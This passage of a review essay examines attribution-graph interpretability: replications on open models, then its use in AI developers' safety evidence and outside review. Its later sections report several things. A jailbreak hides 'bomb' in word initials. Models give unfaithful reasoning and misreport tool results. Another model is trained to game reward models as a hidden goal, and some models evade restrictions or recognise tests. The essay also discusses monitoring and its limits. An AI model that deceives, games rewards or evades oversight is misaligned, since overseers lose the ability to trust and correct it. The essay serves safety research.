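However, *circuit-tracer* is not an independent re-implementation, because its two lead authors wrote it in Anthropic's fellowship programme and the other two, Lindsey and Ameisen, led the original papers. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, provided better evidence by releasing a separate library, Attribute, that supports CLTs. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire also wrote its own code for building and pruning graphs, though it displayed them with Anthropic's interface.

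Outside groups have built working graphs, which is good evidence that Anthropic described the method well enough for others to use. A stricter test would be to run two libraries on the same prompt with the same transcoders. A fixed formula determines the edge weights, so the two graphs should match almost exactly before pruning, and any larger difference would suggest a mistake in one of the programs.

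### The cost of training transcoders

These libraries need transcoders, and training them usually takes the most compute. Anthropic's estimates, given earlier, imply that a server with eight H100 GPUs would need about 26 hours to train a CLT on Gemma 2 2B and 20 days to train one on Gemma 2 9B, if the work divided evenly among the GPUs.

CLTs are large because each feature needs a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. In a model with $L$ layers, a feature in the first layer needs $L$ of them and a feature in the last layer needs one. With the same number of features in each layer, a CLT therefore has

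$$L + (L-1) + \cdots + 1 = \frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

blocks of decoder weights, compared with $L$ for per-layer transcoders. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, which gives 78 blocks instead of 12. Goodfire's CLT for this model has 49,152 features per layer, and each feature vector has 768 numbers. Its encoders and decoders together come to about 3.4 billion parameters, or 27 times as many as GPT-2 Small itself.

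Training takes more memory than storing these parameters, because Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps two running averages for each one. Lindsey and colleagues found that training could become unstable unless these averages had 32-bit precision, although 8 bits worked in some cases. At 32 bits, the averages for a CLT of this size would take up about 27 GB. Saving activations from every layer of Llama 1B for a billion tokens also takes more than 130 terabytes, so most researchers keep a small buffer of activations and refill it during training.

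Per-layer transcoders take fewer resources than cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and are not dramatically worse. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two on GPT-2 with 260 prompts, giving per-layer transcoders four times as many features per layer so that both had roughly the same number of parameters. CLTs generally had higher replacement scores at the same sparsity. The researchers also tried "incremental" CLTs, which save memory by sharing the weights that write to a given layer. These did about as well as per-layer transcoders, and adding a skip connection made them do about as well as ordinary CLTs. The researchers were still investigating why.

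For these reasons, much of the open work, including the studies of planning, faulty reasoning and images described below, uses per-layer transcoders. These studies test attribution graphs in general, but not the cross-layer transcoders used for the Haiku graphs.

Other researchers can use existing transcoders with little compute. Hanna and Ameisen estimate that the experiments in their planning study need about one day on a single H200 GPU and 3 terabytes of disk space.

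### Two Haiku findings in Gemma

The most familiar result from the Haiku study, the two-step path from Dallas to Austin, also appears in Gemma-2-2B. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model first activates "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features. As in Haiku, it also has shortcut paths that run straight from Dallas to Austin.

Hanna and colleagues tested the middle step with a CLT of 2.5 million features. They made one graph for the Dallas prompt and another for a prompt about Oakland, in which they found California features. They then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and strengthened the California ones:

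| Next word | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Sacramento | Below 3.6% | 30.3% |

The swap is good evidence that Gemma represents the state separately from the city and that this representation can determine the answer. It is weaker evidence about how much the model normally relies on the representation, because the intervention was strong and the shortcut paths might produce "Austin" without the Texas features.

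Hanna and colleagues also reproduced the Haiku study's finding that the model seemed to represent a concept separately from the language of the answer. Given "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" (Spanish for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays"), Gemma normally continues with "baloncesto en la NBA". The graph for this prompt has separate features for basketball and for Spanish. When the researchers set the Spanish features to −2 times their original values while Gemma wrote, it continued with "basket for the Boston Celtics".

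The sport stayed the same while the language changed, as the graph predicts. But this is a single continuation, and it is wrong, since Jordan never played for the Celtics. The intervention may have caused the error by disturbing more than the language, or the small model may have made a mistake on its own. Counting the outcomes over many Spanish prompts, with interventions on random features for comparison, would give a clearer result.

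These graphs show that the mechanisms are not unique to Anthropic's models. Hanna and Ameisen go further and take the similarity between Gemma's and Claude's multi-step circuits as a sign that circuits can generalise across model families and sizes. They may be right, but the similarity is between two hand-labelled diagrams. Two models could have the same labels in the same order and still differ in how much each path contributes to the answer.

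### A known answer: how GPT-2 picks a later year

Goodfire chose a harder test, in which GPT-2 Small is given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and should continue with a number greater than 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien partly worked out how the model does this by experimenting on its own neurons. They found MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it, with the boundary shifting as the starting year changes.

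Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features on 100 million tokens of web text. On average, 79 features were active at a time. Token accuracy was 59%, apparently the share of next-token predictions on which the replacement model agreed with GPT-2. The researchers made one graph, for the 1711 prompt. For each of the ten most likely outputs, they took the 16 features with the strongest edges. They then measured how each feature made every possible end year more or less likely, for about a hundred starting years.

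They describe these features among others:

| Feature | Starting years that activate it | End years it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Nearly all, with little difference between them | Above 12, most strongly above 60 |
| 461858 | 06 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | Around 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Low years |
| 399423 | Odd years | Even years |
| 475549 | Mostly years ending in 1 | Years ending in 2 |

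Many features are relevant, but the result differs from the earlier one. Feature 425104 has the strongest edge into the output "18", yet it doesn't track a boundary that moves with the starting year. It promotes 62 even when the war began in 1790. Other features do depend on the starting year, but each covers only a narrow range, so they look more like a lookup table than a general rule. Feature 402486 pushes the answer in the wrong direction.

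The parity feature, 399423, is the strangest. It ranks sixth of 146 features by the strength of its edge to "20", although knowing whether a year is even doesn't help determine whether it is later than another. In ordinary text it is most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "pros and cons" or "right or wrong". Goodfire suggests that it represents opposition in general, with odd and even numbers as one case. The evidence is only a set of example texts and a calculation of the feature's direct effect on the output. Suppressing the feature in GPT-2 and checking whether even years become less likely would test whether the model uses it this way.

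The example texts and the calculated effects also don't match for some features. Judging by its texts, feature 425104 seems to respond to the largest year in a sequence, but its calculated effect hardly depends on the starting year. Goodfire can't explain the difference, but notes that the calculation treats each feature in isolation and was designed for ordinary transformer parts, which write to the residual stream only once.

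The narrow features may appear partly because the analysis starts with one prompt. A feature that responds only to 11 can appear in a graph for 1711 but not in one for 1750. The graph for 1750 may have its own narrow features. About eleven features as wide as feature 461858 would cover every two-digit starting year. The 2023 study pooled many prompts, which favours components that work across all of them. Goodfire suggests that pooling might also remove some distracting features from the CLT's account.

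Individual features can also look odd even when their combined effect follows the right rule. Goodfire could check this by summing the effects of all active features for each starting year. If the total had a boundary that moved with the starting year, the CLT would have recovered the known behaviour, split across several features. If the boundary appeared only after including the error nodes, the features would not have captured the main part of the mechanism.

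The CLT quickly recovered some important parts of the mechanism without the laborious experiments of the earlier study. But someone with only the CLT's features would probably describe a collection of special cases, and might miss the simple comparison that the neurons perform. The earlier account was also incomplete, so some of the new features may be real parts of GPT-2 that it left out.

### Grammar and spelling in small models

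Other open work has found mechanisms that were not in the Haiku study. Lindsey and colleagues describe one in Llama 3.2 1B, which they credit to Hanna and Mueller. Some features are active when a token ends a clause, and others when a token is the subject of a sentence. Their example, "Because the suspect changed the file", can continue with "he was arrested", where "the file" is the object of "changed", or with "was discarded", where "the file" is the subject of a new clause. Changing the clause features changed which continuation the model wrote.

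This result is useful because the graph suggested a mechanism that researchers could test in the model. But it doesn't repeat an earlier finding, so it supports the method's usefulness more than any claim about Haiku.

The review also describes features for single letters, such as "begins with the letter A", which resemble the ones in the acronym example for 18L. These features often match the task imperfectly. To find a rhyme for "bent", models seem to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with dedicated features for "-ent". The model itself may combine several rough rules, or the transcoder may have split one rule into pieces. Lindsey and colleagues leave this question open, and more graphs made with the same transcoder probably wouldn't settle it.

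### What the replicators concluded in August 2025

According to the review, open replications had reproduced many of the original findings, and the graphs were generally sensible, though some components were uninterpretable and some pieces were missing. Error nodes often blocked tracing. The authors also found the mechanisms in small models often less "exciting" than those in Haiku.

The review's verdict comes from people with a stake in the method, including the original papers' lead authors. Their stake makes their admission about error nodes more credible, but it is also a reason for caution about their claim regarding "many of the findings". The review doesn't say which of the Haiku study's ten investigations succeeded, failed or remained untested on open models. Small models also can't do some of the tasks, so a missing mechanism may mean only that the model lacks the ability.

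The paper also says that a graph of one prompt can show how the model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. This limits every comparison between models, because a Gemma graph and a Haiku graph for the same sum might match even if the models used different general methods, or differ even if they used the same one.

### Planning in five sizes of Qwen

The most careful test of a Haiku claim on open models concerns the "rabbit" poem, in which Haiku seemed to plan its rhyme. Changing the "rabbit" features altered both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen turned this into two conditions. A representation of a future word counts as a plan only if it

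- causes the model to write that word later, which they call forward planning, and
- causes the model to write earlier words that make the future word fit, which they call backward planning.

Backward planning is the harder condition to meet. Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already have an "Austin" feature active, and removing it might stop the model from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" next even without that feature, so the feature doesn't influence the words before "Austin".

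The study covered Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. In the simplest task, a prompt such as "Someone who handles financial records is" should be completed with "an accountant". Choosing "an" over "a" requires information about the next word. All five models were usually correct when the answer was "a", since it is the more common answer. The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

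The graphs contained features for the planned word, and these features affected the choice of article. Removing features such as those for "accountant" made the models worse at choosing "an". When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the features by five often corrected it, while multiplying random features did not help. The effects on prompts that required "a" were close to zero, so the models seem to use the plan mainly when it requires a different article from the one they usually choose.

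Hanna and Ameisen tested a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" feature raises the probability of "an" without any planning because it happens to point in nearly the same direction as that output. They changed the planning features while holding all other features at their original values. The effects became much weaker, and strengthening the features now did harm as often as good. So the planning features act largely through other features, such as those that promote "an", as the graph shows. This tests a path much better than only observing that the answer changes.

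They also tested whether a model writes "is" or "are" before a number, with similar success. A third task, choosing between "el" and "la" before a Spanish noun, worked less well.

The results for couplets were more mixed. Hanna and Ameisen generated 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with a perfect rhyme. Its graphs showed little planning at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" became active, and the model attended back to the end of the first line and retrieved the sound it had to rhyme with. Because ordinary attribution graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, they needed separate experiments to show that these features directed the model's attention.

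To test forward planning, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened features for a different rhyme. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is a fairly strong effect, since these models rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time without intervention.

To test for backward planning, the researchers took the second lines written with and without the intervention and removed the last word from each. If the model had adapted its line to the new rhyme, the altered line should make that rhyme easier to complete. But when they steered the model towards the new rhyme, it completed both versions with that rhyme about equally often. Without steering, it still completed the altered lines with the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases. The intervention had changed the wording, but not in a way that clearly prepared for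 the new ending.

The models showed signs of planning over shorter distances. Some features promoted a particular word before it was due, and in larger models they sometimes led to a suitable phrase, such as "in the night". These features were rare in the couplets, and the results depended on the strength of the intervention.

The open models reproduce part of the Haiku finding. They represent upcoming words or sounds and use them, and the largest ones choose an article to fit the noun that will follow. But they don't show the whole-line planning that made the "rabbit" example striking. This negative result has some weaknesses. The program that searched for rhyme features found only a moderate share of them, so the experiments may have left part of the old plan in place. The researchers also chose the steering strength by hand.

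Haiku could still plan whole lines even if Qwen can't, because planning increased with size in Qwen, and Hanna and Ameisen describe Claude as a vastly larger model. But this trend doesn't confirm the claim about Haiku, which was also trained differently and analyzed with a different kind of transcoder.

### Detecting faulty reasoning from the shape of a graph

If graphs contain real information about a computation, a program should be able to use them to predict something it wasn't told. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tested whether graphs reveal mistakes. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve problems step by step, and used *circuit-tracer* to make a graph at the end of each step. The transcoders had 131,072 features per layer and took 32 H200 GPUs to train.

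A program reduced each graph to a list of numbers, such as how many features survived pruning, how strong and influential they were, and how densely they were connected. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell correct steps from wrong ones using only these numbers. For each problem, they kept only the steps up to and including the first mistake, because it is unclear what counts as correct after that.

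They scored the classifier by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct one. AUROC is given here as a percentage, so random guessing scores 50.

| Type of problem | Steps | Wrong steps | AUROC from graphs | Best other method | False alarms when catching 95% of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false logic | 126,624 | 0.2% | 75.87 | 58.81 | 79.17% |
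| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 92.47 | 76.45 | 37.09% |
| School maths in words | 8,737 | 6.6% | 70.17 | 62.55 | 79.61% |

The graphs beat every other method on all three kinds of problem, so they clearly contain information about mistakes, but they are less useful for catching mistakes in practice. Of 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 would be wrong. To catch 114 of them, the classifier would also flag about 3,660 correct steps, so only about 3% of its warnings would be right. Zhao and colleagues don't propose the classifier as a practical checker and say it needs too much computation.

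The result is also weaker evidence about the graphs' edges than it may seem. On arithmetic, leaving out all the measures of how the nodes are connected lowered the AUROC only from 92.47 to 90.89, while leaving out the nodes' strength and influence lowered it to 88.31. Influence depends on the edges, so the connections still matter indirectly. But a classifier given only the transcoders' activations might do almost as well, and that comparison would show how much the graph adds to a list of active features.

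The graphs are also harder to interpret because each one is for the output at the last token of a step, when the wrong result is normally already in the text. A graph may therefore reflect how the model reacts to a mistake as much as how it made one. Graphs from just before the step were less accurate on arithmetic, with an AUROC of 85.95, but still well above guessing. That lower figure is more relevant to finding the cause of a mistake.

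Classifiers trained on one kind of problem worked poorly on another. One trained on arithmetic scored 57.04 on school maths, and one trained on true/false logic scored 44.37, which is worse than guessing. Zhao and colleagues conclude that different tasks produce different patterns of error. A classifier trained on all three kinds of problem did well on arithmetic and school maths, so a monitor of this kind would need examples of the mistakes it is meant to find.

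The researchers also used a graph to correct a mistake. Asked for 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), Llama worked out 5 + 9 = 14 and then wrongly multiplied 7 by 14. A feature associated with multiplication was very active in the last layer. When they set it to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. In another case, they corrected a mistake by strengthening a feature. These are two selected examples, and a feature in the last layer acts almost directly on the next word, so suppressing the multiplication feature would probably make the model less likely to multiply next. The examples don't show how that feature became active too early.

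The study's main description of its graphs lists only tokens, features and outputs, but the graphs also include error nodes. An appendix lists the total and average influence of these nodes among the classifier's inputs. The appendix calls them the model's "direct pass-through states", but in *circuit-tracer* they hold whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. The classifier may therefore recognise some mistakes partly because the transcoders fit the model badly at those moments. That could help detection, but it would not explain the mistakes.

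### From words to pictures

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* extends the method to Gemma-3-4B, which takes pictures and text. A separate network turns each picture into 256 image tokens, which the language model processes together with the words. The researchers trained per-layer transcoders on a mixture of plain text, captioned photographs and questions about pictures.

They report that features combining how something looks with what it means appear only in the higher layers. Their case studies include a maths problem shown as a picture, a link between Mars and the space shuttle, and a hallucination about a hand with six fingers. None of these repeats a Haiku finding, so the work shows that other researchers can adapt the method to a new kind of input.

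Labels are harder to check here because features activate on image tokens, which, unlike words, have no obvious meaning. The researchers used the image network's attention to estimate which part of the image each token represents, and human experts interpreted the resulting maps. A mistake in those maps could give a feature the wrong label even if the graph's numbers were right.

The paper is inconsistent about error nodes. Its definition of the graph leaves them out, but its section on transcoders includes what the transcoders miss as a separate error node. According to the paper, error nodes don't affect how the replacement model runs, so they record the transcoders' mistakes without correcting them.

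The researchers ran all their intervention experiments on Gemma with transcoders in place of its MLPs. When they changed a feature and the output changed as expected, they learned that this replacement model follows the circuit. To find out whether the original Gemma does too, they would have to make the same change with its own MLPs running.

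## Attribution graphs in developers' safety evidence and its outside review

Safety claims matter most for the models that developers deploy, and for a closed model only the developer can make an attribution graph or test it. Anthropic has used graphs to support claims about why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, whether its written reasoning matched its computation, and how a specially trained model pursued a hidden goal. All three claims come from the March 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues. In February 2026, Anthropic also used a graph in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model and its safety tests.)

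### Refusals and a partly successful jailbreak

Claude Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, because mixing them produces a toxic gas, but it will advertise either one alone. Claude's refusals usually begin with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph back from the word "I". They then removed important features in the original model and recorded how its answer changed.

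To see how Haiku refuses in general, not just in one case, the researchers also made graphs for 200 harmful prompts from a public dataset and ranked the features by average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused. Features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in software, fed into features for harmful requests of many kinds. Transcoders trained only on general text had very few refusal features, which suggests that Haiku learned about separate harms from general text and that fine-tuning later connected them to refusal.

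Lindsey and colleagues also studied a jailbreak that hid the word "bomb" in the initials of four words. Haiku spelled out the word, started to comply, and refused only when it began a new sentence. In the graph, separate features supply the letters and nothing combines them, so they conclude that Haiku didn't represent the whole word internally until it had written it.

A CLT graph alone is weak evidence that a step is absent, but in this case other evidence supports the claim. Haiku had about a 10% chance of misspelling the end of the word, as one would expect if it assembled the letters separately. When the researchers activated a "make a bomb" feature on the finished word, Haiku could refuse immediately.

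The graph was less reliable about the late refusal. It linked "However", the word that began Haiku's refusal, to features for new sentences. When the researchers set these features to zero with attention frozen, Haiku mostly refused without saying "However". When they let attention change, Haiku continued to comply. The features therefore mattered largely through attention, which the graph leaves out. In a behavioural test, the jailbreak worked somewhat better when the prompt forbade punctuation, which supported the features' importance.

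For safety, the most important question was why Haiku didn't refuse as soon as it had written the word. The researchers couldn't answer this from the graph because the refusal features were nearly inactive. They had to search for them outside the graph, and found two plausible ones, active at about 30% and 10% of their usual strength.

### Written reasoning that did not match the computation

Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can misrepresent how they reached the answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared an easy problem, the square root of 0.64, with one that Haiku can't work out directly, the cosine of 23,423. On the easy problem, the graph showed Haiku computing the square root of 64, which matched what it wrote.

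On the hard problem, Haiku had to compute a cosine and then multiply it by 5. The user told Haiku that they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The graph shows features for 4 and 5 leading to 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5, and Haiku then presented 0.8 as the value of the cosine. The true value is about 0.76 (with the angle in radians), close enough that a reader couldn't have told from the number alone that Haiku had worked backwards.

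Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved Haiku away from 0.8. In the most convincing test, which didn't involve the graph, the researchers changed the answer the user suggested, and Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. On the square-root problem, Haiku always reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. Anyone who can send prompts to a model can run this test, although the researchers got the idea of what to look for from the graph.

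In a version without the hint, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The researchers found no sign of a calculation in the graph and concluded that Haiku was probably guessing. They are less confident in this conclusion because the method could have missed a calculation. Haiku might, for instance, have used the fact that cosines are often close to 1 or −1.

Lindsey and colleagues describe the examples as somewhat artificial and say they began with a clear guess about the result. Real audits would be harder. The graph also doesn't explain why Haiku attended to the hint.

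### A model with a hidden goal

In separate work, Marks and colleagues had trained the model in this case to exploit flaws in reward models, programs that score a model's answers during training. Its training text included a fictional study of what reward models wrongly prefer, such as chocolate in recipes or a final verse in a poem about the poem itself. Later training rewarded it for acting on some of these preferences and penalised it for mentioning them. It also began to act on preferences that nobody had trained it to satisfy, which suggests a general goal of pleasing reward models.

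Lindsey and colleagues trained a CLT with 10 million features on this model and found one that represented the flaws described in the fictional study. When they placed 100 short questions or statements in a chat format, the feature was active on all of them. Without the chat format, it was active on only one, a request for a poem. Five more features followed a similar pattern, though one was active in only 19% of the chats.

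The researchers claim that these features are tied to the model's role as an assistant and help produce the flawed answers when the topic fits. In the graph for a poem with an extra verse, the features get their input mainly from features for chats and AI. Together with poetry features, they activate others that add something to a finished text. Suppressing the reward-model features had these effects:

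| Behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem | About 48% | About 12% |
| Telling the user to call 911, after a question about law schools | 42% | 6% |
| Telling the user to vote, after the same question | 56% | 0% |
| One-word suggestion for a soup ingredient | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

The percentages for the law-school question come from 50 sampled answers, so the true rate behind the 0% could be several per cent. A comparison with random features, like Birardi and Paulo's on Gemma, would show how much of the fall was specific to the reward-model features.

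These results are good evidence that the features contribute to the behaviour, but they don't show that a graph would have revealed the goal to someone who didn't already know about it. The researchers knew what the model had learned, and the model's training text included documents that described the flaws. They trained the CLT on general text that included those documents but no chats. If a model acquired a goal only during later training, a CLT trained this way might have no feature for it, just as similar transcoders had few features for refusal.

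In the soup example, most of the influence on "chocolate" bypassed the reward-model features and came from ordinary recipe features, such as those for herbs. Lindsey and colleagues think training also gave the model a direct habit of suggesting chocolate. An auditor who looked only for paths through the hidden-goal features would have missed the larger cause.

### A graph in the Opus 4.6 system card

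Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes how the model sometimes misreported what its tools had returned. In one test, a tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, but Opus claimed that the tool had returned 491. Features for deception were active, so the researchers investigated whether Opus intended to mislead the user.

Anthropic made an attribution graph and found two competing mechanisms. One used the tool's result, through a feature for numbers ending in 92. The other used an answer Opus had worked out while reading the question, through a feature for numbers ending in 91, and this second mechanism determined what Opus reported. Anthropic concluded that the wrong report came from attention to the earlier calculation "rather than any intentional deception".

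The graph supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. It shows where 491 came from, but a model hiding the tool's mistake would also need the correct answer, and would probably get it from the same place. To distinguish between the explanations, researchers could suppress any deception features that were active before Opus wrote 491 and check whether it then reported 492. They could also use problems too hard for Opus to solve without the tool. If the conclusion is right, Opus should report the tool's wrong answers to those problems accurately.

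Anthropic's other evidence complicates the benign explanation. After Opus had written 491, features for deception and deliberate error became active. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. For the next token, the oracle described an assistant about to complete a deceptive response. Anthropic therefore thinks that Opus didn't set out to deceive but did then recognise that its report was misleading.

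Readers get much less with this graph than with the earlier ones:

| | Case studies of March 2025 | Opus 4.6 tool result |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | Interactive | Simplified drawing |
| Share of influence from error nodes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Pruning settings | In an appendix | Not stated |
| Interventions | Reported | None reported for this graph |

The Opus graph also uses a different kind of substitute, a "weakly causal crosscoder", so the faithfulness tests on Anthropic's CLTs don't directly apply to it.

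Anthropic gave the graph little weight in its overall judgement. The card's main findings still list falsified tool results as "locally deceptive behavior", and the assessment that Opus posed a low risk of serious sabotage rested mostly on tests of its behaviour. Anthropic describes the card's use of graphs and similar methods as an experiment with practical tools for investigating behaviour.

### From graphs to monitoring

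In the later system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic does not list attribution graphs among the recurring methods it used to study the model's internals. The listed methods include features from a sparse autoencoder at one middle layer, vectors for emotions and personality traits, and a renamed version of the activation oracle. In some cases, the researchers also calculated how strongly features affected the output, but this doesn't show the steps between features that a graph would.

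Anthropic applied these methods to many transcripts. It chose features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking, and flagged training transcripts on which they were unusually active. Another model then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and people read the most worrying groups.

Anthropic based fairly strong claims on such features. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active when early versions of Mythos tried to get around restrictions. According to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, this indicated that the model was aware its actions were deceptive. An active feature is evidence that the model represented the concept, but without an intervention or a traced path, it is weaker evidence that the concept caused the action.

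### What outside reviewers had to work with

Anthropic's first risk report on sabotage did not use attribution graphs as evidence. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk from the company's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible. In *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, an outside commentator noted that the report contained no interpretability methods, and worried about combining many imprecise pieces of evidence, especially if the model might be trying to manipulate the results.

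METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the pilot report before publication. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided unredacted drafts and other materials, and METR obtained further nonpublic evidence in writing and in conversation. METR saw far more evidence than the public does, but Anthropic either selected that evidence or supplied it on request.

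According to METR's (2026) summary, one of Anthropic's four general claims in the next report, on Opus 4.6, is that its alignment assessment "found no evidence" of a problem. That assessment drew on interpretability investigations, simulated scenarios, monitoring of pilot use and external testing. METR again saw an unredacted version of the report and, with some qualifications, thought it generally represented its evidence clearly.

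To test the explanation of the 491 answer, METR would need the graph file as well as the full report. It would also need to run interventions on Opus itself or specify them for Anthropic to run.

Two other organisations tested Opus 4.6 before its release, and neither mentions graphs or other internal evidence in its published statement. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version for three working days and found no sabotage of safety research. The Institute warned that Opus might behave differently when it identifies a situation as a test. Given two conversations, one real and one simulated, Opus picked out the simulated one 80% of the time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but Opus's output so often included statements that it was being tested that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment.

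These difficulties are a good argument for internal evidence, since a model that behaves well only during tests may still have features that reveal what it is doing. But a graph made from a test prompt can fail in a similar way, because a harmful mechanism that operates only when the model represents a situation as real may be inactive on that prompt and missing from the graph.

### Hypotheses, future assurance and claims of absence

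Lindsey and colleagues mainly defend graphs as a way to find hypotheses. Once researchers have a hypothesis, they can often test it with simpler tools, such as a small classifier trained on the model's activations. Finding the right hypothesis is often harder, and the team expects it to become harder still as models improve. On this view, a graph is useful if it leads to a good experiment, as it did with the changed hints.

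They also hope that later methods will support safety audits, which could look for features that are active whenever a model acts as an assistant, as the reward-model features were. But they call the current gaps in understanding "unacceptably large" for guaranteeing that powerful models are safe. They also don't expect CLTs to be the best tool in the long run.

They are most doubtful about using graphs to show that something is absent. In a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use), they think that failing to find a problem would justify only a "very modest update" towards safety. If $p$ is the probability of a dangerous mechanism before the search, and $d$ is the chance that the search would find it if it existed, the probability after an unsuccessful search is

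$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

If $p$ is 10% and $d$ is 25% for one graph, failing to find the mechanism lowers its probability from 10% to about 7.7%. The 25% is only an illustration. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of their prompts, but insight into a prompt is not the same as finding a hidden danger.

Ten unsuccessful graphs would lower the probability that the mechanism is present to about 0.6% if each graph had an independent chance of finding it. But graphs made with the same transcoder all miss mechanisms that the transcoder has no features for. If there is a 50% chance that it has no features for this mechanism, even an unlimited number of unsuccessful graphs can't lower the probability below about 5%.

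A graph covers one prompt, while a safety claim usually covers any prompt users may send. If a mechanism operates on one prompt in a thousand, graphs of 20 randomly chosen prompts have a 2% chance of including one where it operates. For a 50% chance, researchers would need about 693 graphs, or roughly 1,400 hours of work at two hours each.

Monitoring features is a more practical way to find rare cases. In the Opus 4.6 tests, Anthropic found that one group of features related to awareness of being tested was active for relevant reasons on about one in a thousand training transcripts. Researchers could make graphs for the transcripts a monitor flags, though the monitor would still miss concepts nobody had thought to include.

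Current models may be incapable of some rare behaviour. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to take a harmless action 1% of the time. When Mythos was given neither a source of randomness nor a method for creating one, it never took the action in 4,000 attempts. This is some evidence against a model misbehaving at random intervals to avoid detection. It is weaker evidence against a model waiting for a particular cue, because that model can use the cue to decide when to act.

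When a developer uses attribution graphs to claim that a model lacks a harmful property, reviewers most need to know $d$, the probability that auditors using the graphs would find the property if it were present. Nobody has measured $d$ for attribution graphs on a deployed model. A developer could estimate it by training several copies of a model with different hidden goals and giving the graphs to auditors who don't know the goals. The share of goals the auditors found would be a first estimate of $d$, though probably too high, since goals that researchers insert deliberately may be easier to find than those that arise by accident.
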